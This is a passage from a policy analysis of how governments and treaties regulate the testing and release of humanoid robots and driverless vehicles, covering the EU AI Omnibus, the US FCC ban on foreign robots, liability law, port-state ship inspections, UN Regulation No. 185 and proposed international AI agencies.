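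The campaign group EDRi opposed the change. Its *AI Omnibus deal* argues that machinery law may deal with physical safety but was not designed for all the risks of AI, such as a machine that monitors workers or sets their pace. Physical safety is the main concern when robots are released too early, so this objection has less force here than it would for software that selects job applicants. For robots, it matters more that the AI Act's large fines no longer back up the safety requirements and that the Commission has yet to write the new requirements.

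The change also affects how the EU carries out the Council of Europe's convention. When it ratified the convention in May, the EU named the AI Act as its means of regulating private companies. By the end of July, the Act's high-risk rules no longer covered most AI in robots. In its declaration, the EU said that other EU laws may also contribute, so the change probably does not breach the convention. But it shows how much a treaty's effect on companies can change without an amendment to the treaty.

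The AI Act covers high-risk systems already in service before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. This gives makers of products that remain under the Act, such as toy robots, a reason to put a model on the market before August 2028 and then avoid significant design changes.

### The American ban on new foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026, the day after the Omnibus came into force, the United States used market access much more bluntly. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them in the country. The FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. Equipment on the list cannot receive new authorisations.

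An FCC fact sheet (2026) defines advanced robotic devices as "mobile robots, such as humanoids and quadrupeds". The ban applies only to new models. Shops may still import and sell models that the FCC has already authorised, owners may keep using their robots, and the federal government may buy and use any model.

A maker can also ask the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) for conditional approval. If the department decides that a robot or class of robots does not pose the risks in question, the FCC can authorise it.

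By law, the FCC can add equipment to the list only when national security authorities have determined that the equipment is dangerous. In this case, a group of agencies convened by the White House made that determination on two grounds. Reliance on foreign robots could disrupt the American economy if supplies stopped, and foreign governments could take control of the robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans.

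The Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots showed that remote control is a real danger. Whether a robot is banned, however, depends on where its maker produces it, regardless of whether it has such a flaw, and nobody has to show how often it falls. An American humanoid with shared encryption keys is therefore not banned, while a well-tested one from Germany is banned unless the Department of War approves it. An older foreign model with the same flaw can stay on sale if the FCC authorised it before 28 July.

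The ban is poorly targeted as a remedy for premature release, but it shows how much power a large market has. One country shut out new models from the makers of most of the world's humanoids without a treaty or a vote in an international body. That country could in principle make authorisation depend on a safety case instead, but that would require a different law, because the Covered List is only for security risks.

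The ban also changes the competition that is supposed to cause hurried releases. American makers now face fewer new rivals at home, which could give them more time to test. The ban could equally encourage them to rush, because the first company to build enough robots in the United States can win customers that Chinese companies would otherwise have supplied.

### Duties imposed by the home country

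A government can also regulate what its own companies do abroad. In 1977 the United States made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. The companies complained that their foreign rivals could still pay bribes. In 1997 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and several other states agreed on a treaty that requires each of them to pass a similar law. Siemens, a German company with shares listed in New York, paid $800 million to the American authorities in 2008 over bribes in several countries.

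The law against bribery worked on companies because prosecutors enforced it, but they can stop enforcing it. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in new investigations under the law, saying it put American companies at a disadvantage. Prosecutors resumed work in June under narrower guidelines.

A country's safety law rarely covers the products it exports. Under China's Standardization Law, the seller and buyer set the technical requirements for exports in their contract. Unless China makes an exception, the mandatory standards it is drafting for humanoids will protect people in Chinese theme parks but not necessarily the same companies' customers in Brazil. China could regulate those exports at the factory, but its law makes little use of that power.

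European countries have gone further with due diligence laws, which require large companies to look for and prevent harm to people in their operations and supply chains. France passed one in 2017 and the EU in 2024. But in December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to limit the EU law to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to delay it until July 2029. The whole humanoid industry took in an estimated $540 million in the first half of 2026, so a company that makes only humanoids would be well below the turnover threshold. The law also concentrates on suppliers and distributors, and largely leaves out what happens when customers use the product.

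### Paying for injuries abroad

Liability law lets an injured person sue without waiting for a regulator to act. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. Someone hurt by a defective robot does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The maker is liable for defects introduced by its software updates. If the maker has no presence in the EU, the victim can sue the importer.

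England and Wales may adopt similar rules. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products and clarifying who pays for defects caused by later updates, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Courts could also presume that a product was defective when this is exceptionally difficult to prove, unless the maker showed otherwise. This would help a victim who cannot inspect a robot's software.

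A foreign maker can still avoid a lawsuit if the court has no authority over it. Robert Nicastro lost four fingers at work in New Jersey in a metal-shearing machine built by a British company. The company had sold its machines in the United States through an independent distributor. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that Nicastro could not sue the company in New Jersey because it had not aimed its business at that state. A robot maker that sells through distributors might use the same defence. Even if a victim wins, a court in the maker's country may have to enforce the judgment before the victim receives any money.

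Large companies also divide themselves into subsidiaries, each responsible for its own debts. If the subsidiary that sold the robot has few assets, the victim must show that the parent company is liable too, which is sometimes possible. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court allowed more than 1,800 Zambian villagers to sue the mining company Vedanta in England over pollution from its Zambian subsidiary's copper mine. The court held that a parent may be responsible if it takes an active part in managing the subsidiary's activities. A robot maker that runs safety testing for all its subsidiaries would be easier to sue on this basis than one that leaves each to manage itself.

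### OECD guidelines and the UN negotiations

The OECD has published guidelines for multinational companies since 1976, and about fifty governments support them. The guidelines recommend that companies check for harm they might cause, including through technology, and meet the legal safety standards for consumer products. They apply to companies operating in or from the countries whose governments support them, so they would cover a Chinese robot maker with a branch in Germany, even though China has not adopted them.

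Companies have no legal obligation to follow the guidelines, but each participating government must run a National Contact Point, an office that handles complaints. A trade union that believed a maker was putting untested humanoids among warehouse workers could complain there. The office can offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but it cannot make the company take part, fine it or order a recall.

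A company that refuses mediation occasionally faces consequences. In 2015 the Canadian office dealt with a complaint about a mine in Tibet owned by the Vancouver company China Gold International Resources. The company did not respond to the offer of mediation, so Canada withdrew its diplomatic support for the company's business abroad. The threat of losing such support might matter to a robot maker that relies on export credits or on embassies to find customers, but probably not to one that sells online.

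Supporters of binding duties have tried to get a treaty through the United Nations. In June 2014 the UN Human Rights Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to set up a working group to negotiate one on business and human rights. China, India and Russia voted for it, while the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Council's EU members voted against. Many of the home countries of large multinationals therefore opposed the project from the start.

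The 2023 draft would require states to make companies carry out due diligence, to hold them liable for abuses and to give victims access to courts. It would also create a committee of independent experts to examine governments' reports and make recommendations to those governments, so even this treaty would reach companies only through national law. States were still negotiating the text at the working group's eleventh session in October 2025, after more than eleven years. In that time, humanoid robots went from laboratory prototypes to products on sale for $14,000.

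### Moving away

A company that dislikes the rules in one place can move to another. Uber started testing driverless cars in San Francisco in December 2016 without the permit that California required. A week later the state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed the company. One of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg there 15 months later. California's permit might not have saved her, since the state did not test whether a lone operator could stay alert. But the permit would have required Uber to report crashes and the occasions when a driver had to take over, and Arizona required neither.

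Moving helps a company escape some rules much more than others.

| Rule | If the company moves its headquarters | If it moves production |
|---|---|---|
| EU product law | Still applies to robots sold in the EU | Still applies to robots sold in the EU |
| American Covered List | Makes no difference | A move to the United States may free new models from the ban |
| Home-country duties | May no longer apply | Depends on the law |
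| Liability where the injury happened | Claim remains, but the money may be harder to collect | Usually makes little difference |

Rules tied to the sale are therefore the hardest for a company to escape by moving, if it wants to keep the customers. They work less well for small countries, because a maker might give up a market of a million people rather than redesign its robot, but could hardly give up the EU. Small countries can combine their markets by adopting the same rules, or accept approvals from elsewhere, as many do for vehicles under UN agreements. If they accept each other's approvals, a robot approved by the least careful authority can be sold in all of them.

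### Changing the robot after approval

A company can also change its product without moving. In October 2020 Tesla began sending selected customers a software update for its driver-assistance system. It later added a setting that let cars roll slowly through some stop signs. In early 2022, after discussions with the federal road safety regulator, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with another update. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no authority had to approve the feature before it reached public roads.

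The EU's Machinery Regulation only partly covers updates. A change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", meaning that the maker had not foreseen or planned it and that it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. A maker that describes its future updates broadly enough in the original documents may be able to argue that it planned them all. If a notified body assessed the robot, the maker must tell that body about changes that could affect safety, but the maker decides which changes those are.

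### What happened with ships

Shipping has dealt with evasion for longer than any other global industry. Every merchant ship must be registered in a country, whose flag it flies and which is responsible for its safety. Owners can choose almost any country, and some registers have competed for business by charging low fees and checking little. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity.

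In 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities agreed in Paris to inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results. Inspectors can detain a ship with serious faults until the owner repairs it, and a ship detained repeatedly can lose access to ports across the region. Authorities in other regions later set up similar schemes.

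Two features of the scheme are directly relevant to robots. Inspectors apply international safety standards to every ship that calls at their ports, even if its flag state has not accepted them, so an owner gains nothing by registering in a country outside the treaty. The Paris group also ranks flags by how often it detains their ships, and inspects ships from poorly ranked flags more often. This gives owners a reason to avoid lax registers and those registers a reason to improve. Liberia and the Marshall Islands now rank among the better performers.

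Pierre Cariou and colleagues (2008) used 4,080 ship inspections in Sweden between 1996 and 2001 to test whether inspections work. They estimated that ships had 63% fewer faults at their next inspection. This is encouraging, but having fewer faults doesn't necessarily mean having fewer accidents, and owners may fix only what they expect an inspector to look at. Inspectors also pick out ships that seem likely to be in bad condition, and some of those would have had fewer faults the next time anyway, just as a student with an unusually bad mark tends to do better in the next exam.

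Ships can also avoid strict ports, and inspections there have little effect on ships that never need to call. Since 2022 hundreds of old tankers, many with obscure owners and doubtful insurance, have carried Russian oil to buyers outside the sanctions, mostly without calling at western European ports.

Unlike a ship, a robot usually crosses the border only once. Customs officers can stop it on arrival, but after that it may spend years in a shop or a home, where no inspector regularly sees it. Software updates give regulators another chance to check it, because the maker has to contact the robot each time. A regulator could require the maker to register every new version and to show fresh test results before installing any version that affects safety.

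The EU's Machinery Regulation already provides part of what this would require. Under it, a machine must be able to keep a record of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload, and authorities can ask to see the record. An inspector could use it to compare the software version in a shop's humanoid with the one the notified body assessed. If the maker certified the robot alone, the inspector could compare it only with the company's own test results.

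## The UN regulations on driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless vehicles. These are the international rules closest to the proposed remedy, because they deal directly with how a robot's maker tests it, and governments in all the large car markets voted for them.

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known as WP.29, is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Governments meet there with carmakers and technology companies to write shared technical rules for things like brakes and headlamps. WP.29 adopted the rules on automated driving systems as both UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The two have the same technical requirements but very different legal effects.

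### Two agreements with the same requirements

Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties. A party that applies a regulation must accept the approvals that other parties grant under that regulation. If the Japanese authority approves a driverless minibus, for example, the maker can sell it in Germany without a second approval. More than half of the parties took part in the June vote, all in favour, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

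Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries such as the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles. Parties to the agreement set technical rules together, and each then puts them into national law without having to accept the others' approvals. Twelve parties, including Russia, voted for the regulation, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a web page with extracts from the forum's session reports.

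The vote does not oblige a party to the 1998 Agreement to adopt the rules. The party should start its national procedure for adopting all or part of them, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. If it then decides that it cannot adopt them, it only has to give written notice of the reason.

| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement | What it must do now |
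|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Yes | Start its national procedure, then adopt the rules or explain why it cannot |
| China | No | Yes | The same |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Accept other parties' approvals once Regulation No. 185 is in force, unless it opts out |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | The same as the European Union |

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A formal notice dated 30 July gives the 62 parties six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, do so (United Nations, 2026). Otherwise it should take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* says it should take effect in roughly one month, but the formal notice contradicts this. The parties received notice of an earlier regulation on automated lane keeping on 22 July 2020, and it also took effect six months later,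 on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020).

No authority can approve a vehicle under Regulation No. 185 before then, although François Guichard, the secretary of the working party that prepared both texts, told the news agency AFP that a few manufacturers were "already in the starting blocks". The EU will also have to fit the regulation into its own law. According to European Commission (2025), it can do this by making a UN regulation compulsory for approval in the EU or by accepting it as an alternative to the EU's own rules. The EU has had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022.

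China's representative told the working party in January 2026 that the country is writing a national regulation based on the global one, with additional and more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs). The United States has so far taken a less strict approach. On 31 July NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, began updating its 2017 guidance on automated driving, which is voluntary, so companies could ignore it. The planned chapters cover safety management, safety cases and monitoring, much like the UN rules, and the comment period runs until at least July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

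China and the United States, the two countries with no duty to recognise UN approvals, have the big fleets of driverless taxis. The International Energy Agency counted 8,000 of these taxis across the two countries in 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The UN rules will place no new duties on Waymo in Phoenix or on Chinese companies operating in China until their own governments act.

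### One minibus from test track to service

Regulation No. 185 requires an assessment of the company as well as the vehicle. A Japanese company that wants to sell a driverless minibus in Japan and Germany under the regulation, for example, must have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding hazards, deciding who may approve a change and dealing with faults after release. Auditors check these procedures, which must cover the whole life of the automated driving system. An auditor at Uber in early 2018 could have asked who decided to remove the second crew member from the test cars, and on what evidence. Robert Gruendel alleges that Figure AI had no formal safety procedures when he joined, and if this is true, a company like it would fail the audit.

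The company will have done much of its testing in simulation, so it must also show that the simulator is credible. It could brake the real minibus on a wet track, repeat the manoeuvre in the simulator and compare the stopping distances. If the simulated minibus always stops three metres shorter than the real one, thousands of simulated near misses might have been collisions on a real road.

Tests of the real vehicle follow, first on a closed track and then on public roads. On the track, engineers can stage dangerous situations, such as a dummy child running out from behind a parked van, while road trials are better for finding situations that nobody thought of. An assessor may want to repeat some of these tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance accompanying the regulation describes such confirmatory tests.

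The company then combines the results in a safety case. A claim that the minibus will not hit passengers waiting at a stop, for example, might rest on simulations of crowds, braking tests on the track and a limit of 20 kilometres an hour near stops. The authority can ask whether the evidence covers rain, darkness and people in wheelchairs. If the Japanese authority is satisfied with the argument, it approves the minibus, and Germany accepts the approval. In Germany, the minibus may still drive without a person at the wheel only where German traffic law allows it. OICA, the international association of carmakers, wants more agreement between countries on the use of such vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

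In the United States, no authority would have to read the safety case before the sale. Even if NHTSA adopted the same requirements, under the present system the company itself would declare that the minibus met them, and NHTSA could investigate afterwards.

Once in service, the minibus must record data about how it drives. A May 2026 proposal for the final text specified images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs). Such a recording would have covered the whole time between Uber's car first detecting Elaine Herzberg and hitting her. Making the recording compulsory would also make it harder for a company to show the authorities a video that stops too soon, as California said Cruise had done.

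The company must also monitor its vehicles and report on their performance. Crashes are too rare to give an early warning, so regulators are looking for measures that reveal danger sooner. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research that tested two such measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes: the gap to the vehicle in front, and the time left before a collision if neither vehicle changed course. If one crash and one stretch of normal driving were picked at random, ranking them by the gap would show the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, and ranking them by the time to collision would do so about 83% of the time. But the data came from human drivers, and a driverless minibus may crash for different reasons.

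### A competent and careful driver

The regulation requires an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in general, so its comparisons do not directly show that its cars meet the standard.

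An assessor needs a way to turn this phrase into a test. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance that mentions two approaches, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). One is to compare the vehicle with a reference driver, an imaginary person with a fixed reaction time and braking ability. The other is to compare its behaviour with what a careful driver would do.

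Suppose the minibus is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour when a child steps into the road. The reference driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The table compares the results if the assessor assumes this driver reacts in 1 second or in 1.5 seconds.

| Distance to the child | Reference driver reacts in 1 second | Reference driver reacts in 1.5 seconds |
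|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | Hits the child at 37 km/h | Hits the child at 50 km/h |
| 30 metres | Stops in time | Hits the child at 29 km/h |
| 40 metres | Stops in time | Stops in time |

If the minibus hits the child at 25 kilometres an hour from 30 metres, it performs better than the slower reference driver and worse than the faster one. Whether it passes therefore depends on a half-second difference in how a careful driver is defined. A later version of the British proposal would have manufacturers explain how they apply the benchmark and would not presume that any one approach is better, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. A company would then have some freedom to choose the driver its vehicle is compared with, and the assessor would have to be confident enough to reject that choice.

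Assessing a vehicle's behaviour can reveal problems that a reaction-time standard would not. A careful driver slows down before passing a parked van that could hide a child, and so may not need to brake hard. Driving past a stopped school bus, as Waymo's cars did, would also count against a vehicle.

Neither approach can establish how often the minibus will kill someone, so much of the evidence will have to come from monitoring it after approval.

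### Where the procedure could fail

The regulation sets few numerical standards that a vehicle must meet. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Sidley, also describes an approach based on "safety assurance" instead of explicit performance metrics.

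This choice is reasonable because a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, and a company could train its system to pass them without driving well elsewhere. Nobody could verify before release that a system met a numerical limit on deaths. But without pass marks, two competent assessors could disagree about the same safety case, and a weak assessor could approve almost any well-written one.

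In September 2026 the United Kingdom, which helped write Regulation No. 185, listed requirements in it that have no matching instructions for assessing them, and assessment instructions that have no matching requirement. A company would still have to meet a requirement that lacks assessment instructions, but the authority would have to work out for itself how to check.

Most of the evidence comes from the manufacturer, which knows its system far better than any outsider. It chooses the scenarios, runs the simulator and writes the safety case. Audits and confirmatory tests make it harder to invent results, though they may not reveal a dangerous scenario that the company left out. The problem grows when one company supplies the driving software and another builds the vehicle. The United Kingdom and its vehicle approval agency are considering separate approval for the software, which would avoid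 repeating the assessment for every vehicle that uses it. They warn that the companies might withhold information and that it could be unclear which of them is legally responsible. Robot makers that buy their control software would face the same problems.

Software that learns to drive from data is even harder to assess. Japan pointed out in October 2026 that some systems use a single AI model for the whole task, from camera images to steering. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's mistake or find its cause, so Japan has asked whether these systems need separate requirements. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies develop and change their AI, partly to avoid a new approval for each update to a model. That would save a lot of work, but it would mean relying on the company's procedures to catch an update that made the vehicle worse.

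Mutual recognition makes differences between national authorities matter more. In January, Switzerland asked the working party whether the regulation's provisions on the competence of authorities would also apply to authorities that receive approvals. The United Kingdom replied that they would apply only to authorities that grant approvals. This makes sense, because a country that accepts approvals does not need its own experts for every system. Australia, for example, belongs to the 1958 Agreement but issues no type approvals. But people in the receiving country then depend on an assessor their own government did not choose. A company could also seek approval for its minibus from whichever authority seemed easiest to satisfy.

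A receiving country that finds a fault can complain to the authority that gave the approval, but the two may disagree. A similar dispute arose under the EU's system of mutual recognition in 2016, when Germany accused Fiat of illegally switching off emission controls in some of its diesel cars. Italy had approved the cars and maintained that they were legal. The European Commission took legal action against Italy in 2017. WP.29 has no comparable power, and it employs no inspectors to visit manufacturers or check the work of national authorities.

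WP.29 is trying to make assessments more consistent. Experts have drafted guidance on how to interpret the requirements and what evidence to expect. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), its adoption is due to be considered in March 2027, about two months after Regulation No. 185 should enter into force. Authorities may therefore have only a draft to work from when the first applications arrive. A new workshop, which first met on 15 October 2026, lets authorities and companies exchange experience, and the Commission wants to harmonise audits of safety management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Neither the guidance nor these other efforts would let one authority overrule another.

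### Supporters and critics

In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), Guichard calls the rules "a decisive breakthrough", mainly because they replace fragmented national frameworks with a common one. Manufacturers like the prospect of preparing one set of evidence for many markets. In its comments to NHTSA, AAMVA, which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles in North America, supported the emphasis on performance over prescriptive rules (AAMVA, 2026).

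Richard Damm, who chairs the working party, told AFP that the regulation "is not a compromise on safety". The text alone is not enough to judge whether he is right, because the regulation's strictness will depend on what the authorities demand in a safety case. Refusals would help show how strict they are, but there can be none before the regulation is in force.

The industry that has to follow the rules also helped write them. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, the association of European car parts suppliers, credits the association's experts with helping to shape the framework. Trade associations also provided secretaries for the drafting group. Industry experts know the technology, and without them the group might have written requirements that nobody could meet. They would also have had an interest in avoiding expensive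 tests, which might partly explain why there are few pass marks, although the technical reasons are enough to explain it on their own.

Other groups could also take part. In May an expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with how AI affects animals, proposed including animals in the definition of a road user. Some experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, and the working party agreed to look at the proposal again.

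The most detailed criticism concerns vehicles in which a person may have to take over from the system. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, proposed amendments in September and October 2026. They want the system to keep the vehicle under safe control until the driver has taken over, to give stronger warnings to a driver who does not respond, and to interrupt films and other distractions as soon as the handover starts. Two of the proposals address passages they consider unclear or open to misreading. The minibus has no driver, so these gaps would not affect it, but they could matter for private cars that drive themselves only on motorways.

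ETSC is also worried about vehicles that the new rules do not cover. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, it objects to a separate UN regulation that lets a car overtake without the driver's confirmation while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. The death of Elaine Herzberg showed how poorly a person can monitor a self-driving car. A company that found the full approval for driverless vehicles too demanding could instead sell a very capable system as driver assistance, and the approval procedure would then not protect people on the road near that car.

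### How long it took

Canada's representative traced the work back about ten years, to earlier groups on automated steering and intelligent transport. WP.29 set up the working party in 2018, and NHTSA dates the drafting to the last five years. The drafting group held 11 hybrid and 24 online meetings in the final two years. The experts were able to practise on a narrower case with the 2020 regulation on lane keeping.

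The drafting group plans at least two more rounds of amendments to the rules, with final proposals due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The items under discussion include support from remote staff and an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, such as a faulty update that reaches every minibus overnight.

The humanoid industry barely existed commercially ten years ago, so a ten-year process is slow by comparison. The delay did less harm than it might have for driverless cars, because they also developed more slowly than their makers had predicted. Guichard mentions that early forecasts of widespread automated driving did not come true. Humanoids are already entering shops and theme parks, so rules introduced in 2036 would follow many years of use among the public.

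### What humanoids lack

WP.29 already had national authorities with long experience of approving cars. It also had two agreements in place, so governments did not have to negotiate and ratify a new treaty. Under the 1958 Agreement, a regulation takes effect for every party that does not object, whereas the Council of Europe's convention on AI does not take effect until enough governments ratify it. This difference alone may explain much of why the regulations moved so quickly after the vote.

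No international body has the role for humanoids that WP.29 has for vehicles. ISO can write a standard for them, but countries that vote for it do not have to apply it or recognise each other's certificates. WP.29 could not simply extend Regulation No. 185 to humanoids, because the regulation applies to cars, buses, lorries and certain small four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)).

Road vehicles are also a well-defined product to regulate. A bus in Osaka and a bus in Hamburg do much the same job, on roads with lanes, signs and traffic laws. Even so, experts had to propose 93 amendments to older rules, many of which had been written for vehicles with a person at the controls. Humanoids vary much more in what they do. One may carry boxes in a closed warehouse while another entertains children at a theme park, and market researchers disagree on which machines count as humanoids.

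The benchmark of a careful human driver is also hard to extend to other robots. Countries have licensed drivers and counted their crashes for decades, so a careful driver is a reasonably familiar idea. A regulator could compare a robot in a shop with a careful shop assistant, which might work for tasks such as handing over a hot drink but would work poorly for falls. A person who trips puts out their hands and has a soft body, while a robot of the same weight may land rigidly on someone.

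Some robot makers share the interest in a single market that carmakers had. Carmakers had a strong reason to support common rules because they feared that countries would block vehicles designed for somewhere else. Companies with no product to sell show less interest. The motorcycle makers' association told WP.29 that it would not lead work on rules for automated versions of the small four-wheeled vehicles in its field, because its members did not yet make them. Chinese humanoid makers have products and want to export them. Their American rivals have less reason to want common rules at home, now that the United States has closed its market to most new foreign models.

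Rival governments can still agree on testing. The United States and China helped lead the drafting group, together with Canada, the European Commission, Japan and the United Kingdom. They agreed even though an American rule of January 2025 bars Chinese software from connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year. The 1998 Agreement made this easier because it did not require the United States to admit any Chinese vehicles. Russia also voted for the rules, although it, China and the United States have been unable to agree on a treaty on autonomous weapons.

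Governments could use the same approach for humanoids by agreeing on how to test them while keeping control of their own markets. Companies would gain less from this than from mutual recognition, but they could reuse much of their evidence in several countries. The company audit, the safety case and the in-service reports can be used for humanoids as well as vehicles. The EU could ask for them when it writes its requirements for AI in machinery, and China could include them in its mandatory standards for humanoids, without waiting for a new international forum.

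## Proposed treaties and agencies for AI companies

No treaty in force deals with how companies test humanoids, but researchers and campaigners have proposed several treaties and agencies to govern AI companies in general. Most of the proposers were thinking of AI without a body, but some of their ideas could apply to robots. Each proposal's effect would depend on what it restricts, what triggers the restriction, whom it binds, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach.

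### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would leave the supervision of companies to national governments and have an international body supervise the governments. This approach, called jurisdictional certification, has five steps:

1. Governments, companies and civil society agree on minimum standards for how a country must oversee its AI companies.
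2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the job of enforcing them.
3. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) examines the country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the country if both are good enough.
4. Other countries ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries.
5. They also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

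The standards would cover frontier AI models, though Trager and colleagues think the approach could apply more broadly. In their example, countries would require three kinds of licence. A company would need one to develop or release a model that took more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, to train. It would need another to train models with more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would need the third. At full speed, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type, would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days.

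National regulators would check the companies. A country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf, but would have to impose any penalties itself. If a government let its companies break the rules, the whole country could lose its certificate and the trade that depends on it.

One reason to certify countries is to protect trade secrets. An international inspector who studied an advanced model might pass what he learned to a rival state. Less information crosses borders if only the company's own government inspects the model.

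Governments often leave it to others to punish a country that breaks an agreement. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept importing from an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate. They acknowledge that governments would be more reluctant to join such an agreement, and that it could unravel if a key market left.

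The scheme is based on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well countries supervise aviation and publishes the results. If the American regulator finds that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. There were 41 civil aviation accidents worldwide in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers had grown many thousandfold. Aircraft also became much safer for technical reasons, so the figures do not show how much ICAO contributed.

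Compliance with the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that combats money laundering, rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But Trager and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen. Certification for robots could have the same problem, since a country might pass a strong testing law while its companies' robots continue to injure people.

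The import ban could also lead to a trade dispute, because the World Trade Organization's exceptions for protecting life and health usually concern the product itself. Trager and colleagues say these exceptions "arguably" extend to how a company makes the product. A ban based on how well a foreign government supervises its companies has even less to do with the product.

The plan was to agree on the structure of the International AI Organization (IAIO) within six months of a global summit. Trager and colleagues cite as a precedent the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month. Governments have since held AI summits in Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and Delhi but have not created the IAIO.

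### An agency for a few prohibitions

Comprehensive global regulation of AI is "unrealistic and probably undesirable", according to Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*. He thinks existing national institutions can regulate most uses of AI. His hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency would therefore deal mainly with a few prohibitions, or "red lines":

- weapons that can kill without meaningful human control
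- AI that people may be unable to control or contain
- AI that nobody can trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer

The proposed prohibitions would apply to certain types of AI system, regardless of how much computing power they use. The prohibitions would bind states, which would have to control the companies on their territory. The proposed agency would develop safety standards, share information about rogue systems and coordinate the response to emergencies, but it would have no enforcement powers of its own. In an extreme case, the UN Security Council could impose sanctions or authorise force, but the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are based, can each veto its decisions.

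Chesterman argues that wide membership requires weak enforcement, because fewer states would accept stricter rules. To attract members, he would copy the bargain behind the IAEA, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully if they promise not to turn it into weapons. A similar offer would be less attractive for robots, since anyone can buy one without an agency's help.

Some of his doubts about AI in general apply less to robots. For example, he considers large-scale registers of AI systems unworkable because they might have to include every computer program. But robots are physical objects that a government can count, and China has proposed giving each one a code.

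He also mentions a 1972 treaty that makes a state pay for damage on the ground from space objects launched from its territory, even if nobody was careless. He does not propose this for robots, but a similar rule for exported robots would give the exporting country a direct financial reason to make its companies test them.

### Broad duties first, details later

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas examine whether states should start with a framework convention, a treaty in which states agree on broad duties and leave the details to later agreements called protocols. For example, the Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states in general terms to protecting the ozone layer, and two years later the Montreal Protocol set limits on particular gases.

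A framework convention on AI might not restrict anything specific at first. Its protocols would set out the restrictions, what triggers them, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach. The convention would bind the states that joined it, and each protocol would bind the states that accepted it.

A framework convention is easier to start because it leaves the details to later protocols, but those may take a long time. Governments adopted a framework convention on tobacco in 2003, and its first protocol, on illicit trade, came into force only in 2018. Villalobos and Maas warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They favour a hybrid that covers AI broadly but, on issues where states already agree, includes specific duties and ways to enforce them from the start.

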